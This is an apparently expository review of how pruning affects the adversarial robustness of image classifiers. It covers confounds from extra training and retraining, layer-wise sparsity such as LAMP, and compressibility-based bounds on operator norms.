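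An older method, weight rewinding, makes training epochs harder to count. Like some lottery-ticket methods, it resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training. It also resets the learning rate. If the reset goes back to epoch 10, the final weights have been trained for only 160 epochs, although finding the mask took 1,810. A study that uses weight rewinding should report both numbers.

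Competing pruning methods can also receive different amounts of training. Sehwag and colleagues used 20 epochs for HYDRA's pruning step, while the ADMM method they compared it with used 100 and took 1.36 times as long overall. If every epoch takes equally long, the totals are roughly 220 epochs for HYDRA and 300 for ADMM. Both methods started from the same parent checkpoints and used the same kind of adversarial training, and HYDRA's robust accuracy was still up to 3.8 points higher. The imbalance is less worrying here because the method with less training did better.

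### Training the dense network for just as long

To test how much of pruning's benefit comes from the added epochs, Jin and colleagues ran their pruning procedure with the same number of steps and the same learning-rate cycles, but removed no weights. They call this extended dense training. The table gives test error on clean images, averaged over three runs. For extended dense training and pruning, each figure comes from the stage with the lowest error on separate validation images.

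| Network and data | Dense, ordinary training | Dense, extended training | Pruned, learning-rate rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | not given | 23.4% | 23.4% |

Pruned networks do better than dense networks with ordinary training in every row that has both figures, but dense networks with extended training do about as well as the pruned ones or better. For ResNet32, the conclusion depends on the control, because the pruned network is 0.4 points better than the dense network with ordinary training but 0.9 points worse than the one with extended training.

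They also tried other rules for choosing which weights to remove, including random selection. Randomly pruned VGG16s reached 6.4% error, slightly better than the ordinary dense network. Random removal can't single out useless weights, so the gain more likely came from the repeated training. LeNet was the only network on which any pruning method beat extended dense training, with weight rewinding bringing the error down to 1.5%.

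The weight-rewinding results for the other networks fit the same explanation. With weight rewinding, the final weights have had only as much training as the dense network's, and most of the gain disappears. ResNet20 has 8.1% error, compared with 8.2% for its dense counterpart, and ResNet32 has 30.6%, compared with 30.3%. VGG16, though, keeps 0.4 points of its 0.7-point gain.

The results changed when the researchers gave some training images wrong labels. Extended dense training did worse than pruning in nine of the 13 combinations of network, dataset and share of wrong labels they tested. With 30% wrong labels, VGG16 had a test error of 31.5% after ordinary training, 28.2% after extended training and 15.5% after pruning.

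A dense network is large enough to memorize the wrong labels, and longer training doesn't stop it. With 15% wrong labels, average training loss on the mislabelled images was 0.06 for the dense VGG16 and 3.28 for the pruned network, so the pruned network mostly hadn't memorized the wrong labels. Having fewer weights also protected narrow dense networks to a similar degree. With 30% wrong labels, the best narrow VGG16 reached 17.4% error, close to the pruned network's 15.5%. In these experiments, longer training explains most of pruning's benefit on ordinary data, while having fewer weights explains most of it on badly labelled data.

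Jin and colleagues measured only clean test error, so neither conclusion necessarily holds for robustness. In many of the robustness comparisons described so far, including that of Merkle and colleagues, the parent stops training when pruning begins, so the effect of the extra training rounds is unknown.

It is also hard to predict which of the two patterns robust accuracy would follow. Adversarial training tends to overfit more, which makes it resemble the case with wrong labels, where removing weights did help. But this is only an analogy, and testing it would require extended adversarial training of a dense network.

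### Changing only the retraining

Two networks with the same sparsity can perform quite differently depending on how they were retrained. In 2020 Renda, Frankle and Carbin compared several retraining methods and found, as Jin and colleagues summarize it, that resetting the learning rate (learning-rate rewinding) is enough to get the best accuracy at a given size, without also resetting the weights (weight rewinding). Jin and colleagues later found that this advice fails when the labels are unreliable. Both methods remove the smallest weights, but across 18 combinations of network, dataset and share of wrong labels, weight rewinding did better on ten and learning-rate rewinding on two. On MNIST with 15% wrong labels, the lowest error was 4.4% with weight rewinding and 10.0% with learning-rate rewinding.

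Researchers have also disagreed about whether a pruned network needs its inherited weights. Liu and colleagues argued in 2019 that it doesn't. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Liu's team found that training from scratch matched or beat the best pruning methods of the time, and concluded that the useful product of pruning is the network's shape. Later robustness results mostly suggest that the inherited weights help. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Jordao and Pedrini got more robust networks from fine-tuning than from training from scratch, and the small networks that Ye and colleagues trained from scratch nearly always did worse than pruned ones.

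But the size of that advantage depends on the training procedure. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues replaced their combined pruning and adversarial training with the simpler method of pruning first and retraining afterwards. For a ResNet pruned from width 16 to width 1, this lowered robust accuracy from 37.99% to 36.18%. The network trained from scratch at width 1 scored 34.40%, so pruning lost about half of its lead.

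With the simpler recipe, larger parents also led to lower scores. A width-1 network scored 38.05% when pruned from width 2, 36.77% from width 4 and 36.18% from width 16. With the combined procedure, it scored about 38% regardless of the parent's size. A study that tested only the simpler recipe could conclude that large parents are a handicap.

Leaving out retraining does not solve the problem, because the test would then show only that the networks no longer work. When Ye and colleagues left it out, almost every network fell to 10% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, which is the same as guessing among ten classes.

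### When longer training lowers robustness

More epochs of ordinary training often improve clean accuracy or leave it about the same. But in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images can start to fall after a certain point, even as it keeps rising on the training images. This is called robust overfitting, and the standard reference is *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). Pavlitska and colleagues credit that paper with improving on the original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues simply by stopping early.

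Extra epochs can therefore bias a robustness comparison in either direction. In a hypothetical example, a dense network peaks at 50% robust accuracy after 100 epochs and falls to 46% by epoch 200, while a network pruned from it reaches 48% at its best. The pruned network is two points better than the final dense network but two points worse than the dense network at its peak. A researcher who saves the best version of one network and the last version of the other could get either result without noticing.

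The bias can also make pruning look worse. If the dense network stops training at its peak robustness and the pruned one is then retrained on a long fixed schedule, the pruned network may lose robustness through overfitting alone. If pruning reduces overfitting, as Ye and colleagues suggest, that would be a real effect of compression. Plotting both networks' robust accuracy throughout training would show which of these happened.

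The measure used to decide when to stop training also matters, because clean accuracy and robust accuracy may peak at different epochs. In their main experiments with adversarial training, Barsbey and colleagues monitored performance on attacked validation images. When they fine-tuned pruned networks, they instead trained until convergence on ordinary validation images. That rule makes sense if clean accuracy is the goal, but it could stop training well before or after robustness peaks.

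### Retraining with a different objective

Two networks that both had "adversarial training" may still have been trained differently. Barsbey and colleagues varied the share of adversarial images in each batch while training a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, the network scored 0.2% when 5% of the images were adversarial, 3.2% at 10%, 11.3% at 25% and 17.9% at 50%. Changing this setting between training and retraining could easily outweigh the effect of pruning.

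The mismatch is worse if someone adversarially trains the parent and then retrains the pruned network on clean images. The retraining doesn't reward robustness, so a drop in robustness may come from the change of objective rather than from pruning. Adversarially retraining a network pruned from an ordinarily trained parent would have the opposite effect and make pruning look like a powerful defence. In the survey by Piras and colleagues, nearly all the methods that prune after training use adversarial training in both stages. The exceptions include SR-GKP, which uses ordinary training in both, and PwoA, which retrains the pruned network to imitate the outputs of its robust parent.

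*Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019) has a useful design for separating the effects of training before and after pruning. It prunes VGG16 networks that have had ordinary or adversarial training, then compares no fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning and adversarial fine-tuning. Adding an unpruned network with the same training to each of the six combinations would show how much the training alone changes robustness.

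Data augmentation raises the same problem. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) reports gains of up to 4.29 points after a few epochs of fine-tuning on images without adversarial perturbations. If the dense networks were not trained on the augmented images used in that fine-tuning, some of the gain may come from the more varied data.

### Does retraining itself do harm?

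Barsbey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can itself make a pruned network less robust. They took a ResNet18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, pruned the same share of filters from every layer and fine-tuned the network. As they pruned more, robust accuracy after fine-tuning fell much faster than clean accuracy, and this difference was larger than before fine-tuning. They saw the same pattern when the fine-tuning was adversarial, so switching to clean images can't fully explain it. They conclude that fine-tuning is a separate source of vulnerability and link it to their theory that a few dominant parts of a layer make the network sensitive.

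The curves don't quite establish that fine-tuning harms robustness. Fine-tuning may restore clean accuracy more easily than robust accuracy, which would widen the gap between them even if both improved. Fine-tuning the unpruned parent in exactly the same way would help distinguish these explanations. If the parent's robustness also fell, the retraining would be the cause, but if it held steady, the cause would be the combination of pruning and retraining.

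Retraining helped in other experiments. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) reports that adversarial retraining improved both clean and robust accuracy for most pruned networks. Many of them outperformed the dense networks they came from, though the extra epochs of adversarial training may have contributed.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* compares pruned networks before and after retraining, and a network badly damaged by pruning has a lot of robustness to regain. Barsbey and colleagues emphasize how far robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy as pruning gets heavier, which could happen even if retraining raises robust accuracy. The studies also pruned differently. The earlier study tested several methods, including removing single weights, while Barsbey and colleagues removed whole filters.

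### The learning rate as a common cause

Matching the number of steps isn't enough if the learning rates differ, because high learning rates can change both how robust a network is and how well it tolerates pruning. In the worked example, the iteratively pruned network trains for 850 epochs at the highest learning rate, compared with 80 for its parent.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, though they study a different kind of robustness. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In one of their datasets, coloured handwritten digits, the colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images, so a network can do well on them using colour alone. They trained networks at a range of learning rates and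 tested them on images where colour no longer helped. To measure compressibility, they deleted between 10% and 90% of the neurons or filters and checked how much accuracy remained.

Higher learning rates improved both results across several datasets and architectures, until training became unstable. The researchers suggest an explanation for the improved robustness. High learning rates make the weights grow quickly, which makes the network overconfident. It then makes confident mistakes on the few images whose colour is misleading, and the loss function penalizes such mistakes so heavily that these images come to dominate training. This pushes the network to learn shapes.

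Robustness and compressibility rise together across these networks, but the learning rate could produce the whole relationship without either property affecting the other. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that compressible networks are more robust in general, or that compressing a network would make it more robust.

The relationship looks different for adversarial robustness. In a smaller experiment for their 2025 study of compressibility, Barsbey and colleagues raised the initial learning rate of a network trained on MNIST. Robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks improved at first, but the benefit quickly faded once the higher rates began to concentrate the weights in fewer neurons. They attribute the decline to compressibility, which may be right, but another effect of the higher learning rates could also have caused it.

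### A dense control with the same training

The way to separate these effects is to retrain a dense copy of the parent alongside the pruned one. If $A_{\text{ext}}$ is the robust accuracy of that dense copy, the difference between the pruned network and its parent splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pruned}} - A_{\text{parent}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{pruned}} - A_{\text{ext}})}_{\text{removing weights}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{ext}} - A_{\text{parent}})}_{\text{extra training}}$$

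For learning-rate rewinding or ordinary fine-tuning, the procedure is simple:

1. Train the parent, save it and make two copies.
2. Prune one copy and leave the other whole.
3. Retrain both for the same number of steps, with the same learning-rate schedule, objective, attack settings and augmentation. If pruning takes several rounds, reset the learning rate of both copies at the start of each one.
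4. Apply one stopping rule to both, based on robust accuracy on validation images that play no part in the final test.

One run of the dense copy can provide the controls for every sparsity level. For example, its state after five rounds is the control for the network pruned five times. In the worked example, this run adds 1,650 epochs, nearly doubling the total training. Weight rewinding needs less extra training, because resetting a dense copy to its early weights each round only repeats the parent's original training. A few ordinary dense runs are then a reasonable control for the final weights.

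A size-matched dense network also needs matched training, which can take a lot of computation. Jin and colleagues estimated that matching iterative pruning would multiply the computation for their narrow networks by about ten, because each width has to be trained from scratch. For that comparison, they switched to one-shot pruning and trained every narrow network for the same number of steps on the same schedule.

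With adversarial training, the study should also report the best version of the dense network from any point in its training. If the dense copy overfits during the extra epochs, the pruned network may beat it only by overfitting less. Stopping the dense network's training earlier could give the same benefit without pruning. If a method prunes during training, there is no separate retraining stage to copy, and the nearest equivalent is to run the same code with the target sparsity set to zero.

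## Specifying what is removed

Two studies can use the same parent network, training and sparsity and still prune differently. Sparsity measures only how many weights are removed, but a network's robustness also depends on whether they are removed individually or as whole filters, which layers they come from, and how the remaining weights are arranged.

### Single weights and whole filters

Piras and colleagues ran four methods in both unstructured and structured form. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

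| Method | Unstructured, 90% | Structured, 90% | Difference | Unstructured, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 43.68% | 37.30% | −6.38 | 37.21% |
| HARP | 45.40% | 41.59% | −3.81 | 45.50% |
| PwoA | 45.35% | 28.56% | −16.79 | 28.95% |
| TwinRep | 42.93% | 44.30% | +1.37 | 36.10% |

At 90% sparsity, three of the four methods do worse when they remove filters than when they remove individual weights. The difference is largest for PwoA, whose dense parent scores 49.48%. Unstructured pruning lowers that score by about 4 points and structured pruning by almost 21, so a study of PwoA could find that 90% sparsity does modest or severe damage, depending on which kind of pruning it tested.

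The usual explanation is that unstructured pruning can remove the least useful weights wherever they are, while structured pruning has to remove the useful weights in a filter along with the useless ones.

Structured and unstructured pruning may also leave very different numbers of weights at the same stated sparsity. Piras and colleagues define sparsity in terms of "parameters", which they use to mean either single weights or whole filters, so 90% structured sparsity may mean that 90% of the filters are gone. Removing filters also removes input channels from the next layer. A layer that keeps a tenth of its filters and a tenth of its input channels keeps only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ of its weights, which is 99% sparsity.

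The last column of the table fits this reading. RADMM and PwoA score almost the same with 90% structured sparsity as with 99% unstructured sparsity, and their clean accuracies also agree to within a point. The calculation applies most directly to these two methods because only they remove an equal share from every layer. On VGG16 the agreement is close for RADMM (31.79% and 31.30%) but looser for PwoA (18.39% and 15.43%). This doesn't prove what the code counted, but if the reading is right, most of the apparent penalty for removing filters in these two methods comes from having about a tenth as many weights left.

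TwinRep is harder to explain. It prunes during training and represents each weight as the product of two learned numbers, which pushes weights towards zero. Piras and colleagues suggest that TwinRep benefits from letting sparsity vary between layers, but HARP does that too and still loses robustness when it removes filters. The exception also appears only on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, TwinRep's ResNet18 scores 46.72% with unstructured pruning and 45.10% with structured pruning.

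A study of structured pruning should report both the share of filters removed and the share of weights removed, along with the number of bits per weight if it also uses quantization.

### Spreading the removal over layers

How pruning divides the removal between layers can matter as much as which weights it picks. Piras and colleagues tested this with magnitude pruning, the simple method of deleting the smallest weights. They compared the plain version with one that sets a different sparsity for each layer by a rule called LAMP (layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning). These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10:

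| Network and division between layers | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, equal shares | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| ResNet18, LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| VGG16, equal shares | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| VGG16, LAMP | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

At 99% sparsity, LAMP gives the ResNet18 almost seven extra points. With LAMP, magnitude pruning beats five of the ten unstructured methods in the benchmark, most of which choose weights in more complicated ways, compared with only three when it uses equal shares. A paper that compares a sophisticated new method with equal-share magnitude pruning could easily credit the method with a gain that comes from how pruning is divided between layers.

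Removing the same share of weights from every layer can leave small layers with very few. The first layer of a standard VGG16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 in total. At 99% sparsity it keeps 17 weights, so at least 47 of its filters are empty, and all the information later layers receive about an image has to pass through those 17 weights. A late layer with 512 filters and 512 input channels still has more than 23,000 weights at the same sparsity.

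Global magnitude pruning applies one threshold to the whole network, which creates a different problem. If the weights in one layer are generally small, the threshold can delete nearly all of them, however important the layer is. LAMP, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Layer-adaptive Sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, avoids this by judging each weight relative to the others in its layer. With the weights of a layer sorted from smallest to largest, the score of weight $u$ is

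$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{w_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} w_v^2}.$$

The denominator includes the weight itself and all the larger ones in the layer. LAMP then deletes the weights with the lowest scores across the network. Suppose one layer has the weights 3, 4 and 5 and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The scores are 0.18, 0.39 and 1 in both layers. If LAMP has to delete four of the six weights, it keeps the largest one in each layer, whereas a global magnitude threshold would delete the entire second layer and cut the network in two. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so LAMP can't empty a layer until every layer is down to its largest weight.

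The formula comes from asking how much a deletion can change the network's output. For one layer with weight matrix $W$ and pruned version $\widetilde{W}$, the largest possible change for an input of length 1 is the spectral norm of $W - \widetilde{W}$. This is hard to minimize directly, but it can't exceed the Frobenius norm $\|W - \widetilde{W}\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Deleting the smallest weights makes the Frobenius norm as small as possible. For a network of $d$ layers in which only layer $i$ is pruned, Lee and colleagues derive the bound

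$$\text{largest change in output} \;\le\; \frac{\|W^{(i)} - \widetilde{W}^{(i)}\|_F}{\|W^{(i)}\|_F} \;\prod_{j=1}^{d} \|W^{(j)}\|_F .$$

The product is the same whichever layer loses a weight, so only the fraction differs between layers. The LAMP score is the square of this fraction when one weight is removed from a layer whose smaller weights are already gone.

LAMP prunes the first and last layers of a network lightly. When Lee and colleagues pruned a VGG16 until 3.52% of its weights remained, LAMP kept about 79% of the first layer and 62% of the last. At extreme sparsity, it left roughly the same number of weights in every layer. Their tests measured clean accuracy, where the differences between methods can be even larger than in the robustness results. With 1.44% of an EfficientNet-B0's weights left, LAMP reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.8% for a competing way of setting each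 layer's sparsity.

How pruning is divided between layers also changes how much extra rounds of pruning and retraining appear to matter. With 1.15% of a VGG16's weights left, pruning gradually over many rounds beat pruning in one shot by 41.62 points under equal shares, but by only 1.09 points under LAMP.

Piras and colleagues believe that layer-wise sparsity also explains why HARP and FlyingBird are the only methods in their benchmark above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Both optimize the share removed from each layer. A comparison of HARP with PwoA, which removes an equal share from every layer, supports this explanation. The two methods started from the same ResNet18 parent and scored almost the same at 90% sparsity, but at 99% PwoA fell to 28.95% while HARP stayed at 45.50%. However, they also retrain and choose weights differently, so the benchmark doesn't show how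 much of the difference at 99% comes from the share removed from each layer.

### How a compressible layer can amplify an attack

LAMP limits how much pruning changes a network's output, but not how much an attack on the input changes it. A pruned network could therefore match the original network's outputs closely and be just as easy to fool. Barsbey and colleagues instead study how strongly a layer can magnify an attack when a few parts of the layer hold most of its weight.

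They start with a definition of compressibility. Take a list of numbers $\theta$, keep the $k$ largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero, and call the result $\theta_k$. The list is $(q, k, \epsilon)$-compressible if

$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q} \le \epsilon ,$$

where $q$ selects the norm. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the attacker's budget.) If both $k$ and $\epsilon$ are small, a few entries account for almost the whole list. A second number, the spread $\beta$, describes how uneven those few entries are. The $k$-th largest entry is $(1-\beta)$ times the largest. Barsbey and colleagues give the example of the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1). Keeping two entries discards a seventh of the total in both cases, but the spread is 0.8 in the first list and 0 in the second.

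For structured compressibility, the list has one entry for each part of a layer. For neuron compressibility, each entry is the sum of the absolute weights in one row of the weight matrix, where a row holds the weights feeding one neuron (or one filter). For spectral compressibility, the entries are the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. A layer with only a few large singular values is close to low-rank, so a product of two much smaller matrices can replace it.

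Three norms connect this to robustness:

$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \|W\|_2 = \sigma_1, \qquad \|W\|_\infty = \max_i \textstyle\sum_j |w_{ij}| .$$

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the weights. The other two are operator norms, which measure the most the layer can amplify a perturbation. $\|W\|_2$ is the most the layer can multiply the perturbation's Euclidean length, and $\|W\|_\infty$ is the most it can multiply the perturbation's largest entry.

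A layer with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and a layer with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 2. The first preserves the length of every perturbation. The second removes perturbations in three of the four directions and doubles those in the fourth. A perturbation in a random direction has the same average squared length after either layer, so only an attacker who looks for the sensitive direction gains from the second layer.

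The general bound for spectral compressibility takes a few steps. By definition, the $k$ largest singular values add up to $(1-\epsilon)$ times the sum of all of them. Each is at least $(1-\beta)\sigma_1$, so their sum is at least $k(1-\beta)\sigma_1$. For a layer of width $h$, the sum of all the singular values is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_F$. Putting these together gives

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k} \cdot \|W\|_F .$$

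The ceiling rises as fewer directions dominate (smaller $k$) and as the dominant ones become more uneven (larger $\beta$). The bound for neuron compressibility is similar:

$$\|W\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\epsilon_r}{k_\nu} \cdot \|W\|_F .$$

Here $k_\nu$ is the number of dominant rows and $k_r$ is the number of dominant weights within each row. Concentrating a layer's weight in a few rows raises the upper bound, while concentrating each row in a few weights lowers it.

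The simplest way to go from one layer to a whole network is to multiply the operator norms of all the layers. This is too pessimistic because it assumes that each layer's output points in exactly the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. Two layers with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) multiply a perturbation by 4 if they line up, but if they are at right angles, the second layer erases whatever the first one amplified. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply the product by alignment terms between 0 and 1. The result is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which they use to bound how much an attack can increase the loss in a two-class problem.

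In a network with two hidden layers that sorted MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9, the bound was about ten times larger than the measured increase in loss, but the two were closely correlated (0.947) as the rank of the layers varied. Attacks also behaved as the theory predicts. In a baseline network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 adversarial perturbations used all 20 leading directions of the first layer, while in a spectrally compressible network they concentrated on a few.

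### Keeping weight size out of the comparison

Doubling every weight in a layer doubles its operator norm but leaves $k$, $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ unchanged, so compressibility doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. A training method that makes a network more compressible and also shrinks its weights could therefore raise or lower the network's robustness, depending on which effect is larger.

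Group lasso, a common way to prepare a network for filter pruning, does both. It adds the Euclidean lengths of a layer's rows to the training loss as a penalty, which tends to push some rows to zero. Suppose four rows each have length 1, for a penalty of 4. Shrinking every row to length 0.5 halves the penalty, and so does setting three rows to zero and lengthening the fourth to 2. But if the rows are at right angles, the layer's largest stretching factor is 0.5 after the first change and 2 after the second.

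Barsbey and colleagues replaced this penalty with a scale-invariant version, which divides the sum of the row lengths by the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, shrinking the rows uniformly leaves this ratio at 2, while concentrating the weight in one row lowers it to 1. They also ran ordinary group lasso on a ResNet18 for comparison. It slightly increased robustness at very low strengths, but robustness fell at higher strengths. Researchers who tested only a weak penalty could have concluded that structured sparsity improves robustness.

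The fully connected networks had a stricter control, which reset each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm after every training step. The convolutional networks had the ratio penalty and standard weight decay instead, which removes the incentive to shrink the weights but doesn't hold their size constant. The evidence that concentration alone causes the damage is therefore strongest for the fully connected networks.

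In another experiment, they looked for universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool a network on many different images. Training with larger weights made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but didn't make them vulnerable to universal perturbations. Training for compressibility made them vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This fits the theory, because a perturbation in a direction to which the whole layer is sensitive should work against many images.

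The last control was to compare networks before any pruning, which avoids confounds from pruning and retraining. Most of the experiments therefore test the effect of making a network easy to prune, rather than of pruning it.

### Results as compressibility rises

Most of the results appear only as curves, but the appendix gives numbers for two transformers, a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN. Both were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with a group lasso penalty. Barsbey and colleagues use an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255 for fine-tuned networks like these.

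| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, robust | Swin, clean | Swin, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

From the weakest penalty to the strongest, Swin's clean accuracy falls by 1.4 points and its robust accuracy by 30.1, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the decline in robustness. The ViT results are weaker evidence, because clean accuracy falls by 9.1 points while robust accuracy falls by 27.2. Barsbey and colleagues don't specify which version of group lasso they used here. If it was the ordinary one, it also shrank the weights, which their theory implies would have helped robustness, so the effect of concentration may be larger than it appears.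 The penalty strengths in the table can't be read as levels of sparsity, because they don't show how many filters could be removed.

Robustness also fell as compressibility rose in fully connected networks, ResNet18, VGG16 and a WideResNet, though in the ResNet18 and the WideResNet it first rose slightly at low levels of neuron compressibility. The vulnerability carried over to a new task when the researchers trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100 and then retrained only the final layer for CIFAR-10. The networks with more compressible layers were again easier to fool.

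Adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255 made all the networks more robust, but robustness still declined as neuron compressibility rose, in much the same pattern. Spectral compressibility gave a similar result under $L_2$ attacks. These results are published as curves without numerical values, so the size of the decline can't be compared with the table above.

Barsbey and colleagues also trained networks to have unstructured compressibility by penalizing the absolute size of individual weights, either alone or alongside one of the structured penalties. Unstructured compressibility compensated for the harm from neuron compressibility under $L_\infty$ attacks, but not for the harm from spectral compressibility under $L_2$ attacks.

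For example, suppose a layer's only nonzero weights are in one row, which is either (1, 1, 1, 1) or (2, 0, 0, 0). Both versions have a Frobenius norm of 2. An attacker who can shift every input by up to $\epsilon$ can move the neuron's output by up to $4\epsilon$ in the first version but only $2\epsilon$ in the second, so the sparse row halves the maximum shift. If the attacker is instead limited to a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$, the maximum shift is $2\epsilon$ in both versions, so sparsity doesn't reduce it.

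### From compressible networks to pruned ones

These experiments are good evidence that training a network to concentrate its weights can make it fragile, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing weights from a network that is already trained. Deleting whole filters can't increase either operator norm of the layer they belong to, and discarding a layer's smallest singular values can't increase its spectral norm. The network as a whole can still become more sensitive, even without retraining. For example, if two identical neurons feed the next layer with weights of 1 and −1, they cancel each other, and deleting one lets through perturbations that had no effect before. Deleting single weights can even increase the layer's own spectral norm. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, and setting the −1 to zero raises it to 1.62.

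Barsbey and colleagues did prune some of their networks, and the result complicates their conclusion. They adversarially trained two ResNet18s, a compressible one with the ratio penalty and an ordinary one without it, then removed increasing shares of filters from each. Before pruning, the ordinary network had the higher robust accuracy. As they removed more filters, the ordinary network collapsed, while the compressible network kept considerably more of its clean and robust accuracy. The compressible network did not match the unpruned ordinary network at any sparsity.

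So compressibility reduces robustness when the network is left whole but preserves it when most of the filters are removed. An engineer who needs the smaller network would do better to start from the compressible one, even though it was less robust before pruning. Barsbey and colleagues reasonably see this as a tension between robustness and compressibility, but that tension is not a reason to avoid compressible networks when heavy pruning is certain.

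How they spread the removal over layers mattered here too. They chose a common value of $\epsilon$ and removed as many filters from each layer as that value allowed, rather than an equal share from every layer. They also discouraged large differences in size among the top 5% of filters, which reduces the spread $\beta$. Together, these changes improved clean and robust accuracy after pruning.

The theory itself has some gaps. An upper bound on sensitivity shows how fragile a network could be, without showing that it is. In the example with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0), the formula gives a ceiling of 4, although the true value is 2. When $k$ is below $\sqrt{h}$, the ceiling can be higher than $\|W\|_F$, which the spectral norm never exceeds anyway. Barsbey and colleagues partly answer this with lower bounds in their appendix. For spectral compressibility,

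$$\|W\|_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1 - h\epsilon^2}{k}}\; \|W\|_F ,$$

which gives exactly 1 and 2 for the two example layers. If the Frobenius norm is fixed and almost nothing lies outside the top $k$ directions, a smaller $k$ does force the layer's worst case upwards. But this holds for a single layer. There is no matching lower bound for a whole network, where poor alignment can cancel the amplification, and in their measurements alignment showed no consistent trend as compressibility rose.

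Sensitivity also matters only relative to the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the chosen class and the runner-up. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the weights after training multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the network classifies every input, clean or attacked, as it did before. A layer that amplifies the sensitive direction may also amplify the difference between two classes, if that difference lies in the same direction. Whether this helps the attacker more than the classifier has to be measured, so the drop in measured robust accuracy is better evidence than the bound.

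Barsbey and colleagues also measured operator norms in ResNet18s pruned with HARP and with a method that removes groups of convolution kernels. Both kinds of pruned network had lower norms than their baselines, although neither method explicitly controls norms. Adversarial training could explain HARP's lower norms, because its baseline used standard training data and equal shares. The kernel method involves no adversarial training, so its result is more informative.

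### Theories in which sparsity protects

Guo and colleagues reach a more favourable view of sparsity by starting from a linear classifier, which chooses between two classes by the sign of $w^\top x$. They assume that the classes are equally common and that the classifier gets a share $t$ of each right. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. Then

$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\epsilon\,\|w\|_1},$$

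where $r_2$ is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, counting misclassified inputs as zero, and $r_\infty$ is the accuracy under FGSM. The sum of absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, appears only in the $L_\infty$ result, so sparse weights have an advantage there but no particular advantage against $L_2$ attacks. Barsbey and colleagues found the same division in their experiments with unstructured penalties, which suggests that the two groups disagree less than their titles imply.

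The advantage of sparsity also depends on which weights are removed. If the class averages differ by $d$ in every input, the ratio $w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)/\|w\|_1$ equals $d$ for both of the earlier classifiers, $w = (1,1,1,1)$ and $w = (2,0,0,0)$, so sparsity doesn't help. If the averages differ only in the first input, sparsity raises the ratio from $d/4$ to $d$. Sparsity helps when the deleted weights increased the attacker's effect on the output but did little to separate the classes.

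For deep networks, the favourable theorem about random deletion is weaker than it appears. Its upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant is $c\,(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ grows with sparsity. The constant $c$ is computed from the original weights, so it doesn't reflect how deletion shrinks their overall size. In the outline of the proof, $\eta$ comes from the chance that the last hidden layer switches off completely because its units receive no signal. Such a network is perfectly robust, but only because it gives the same output for every nearby input.

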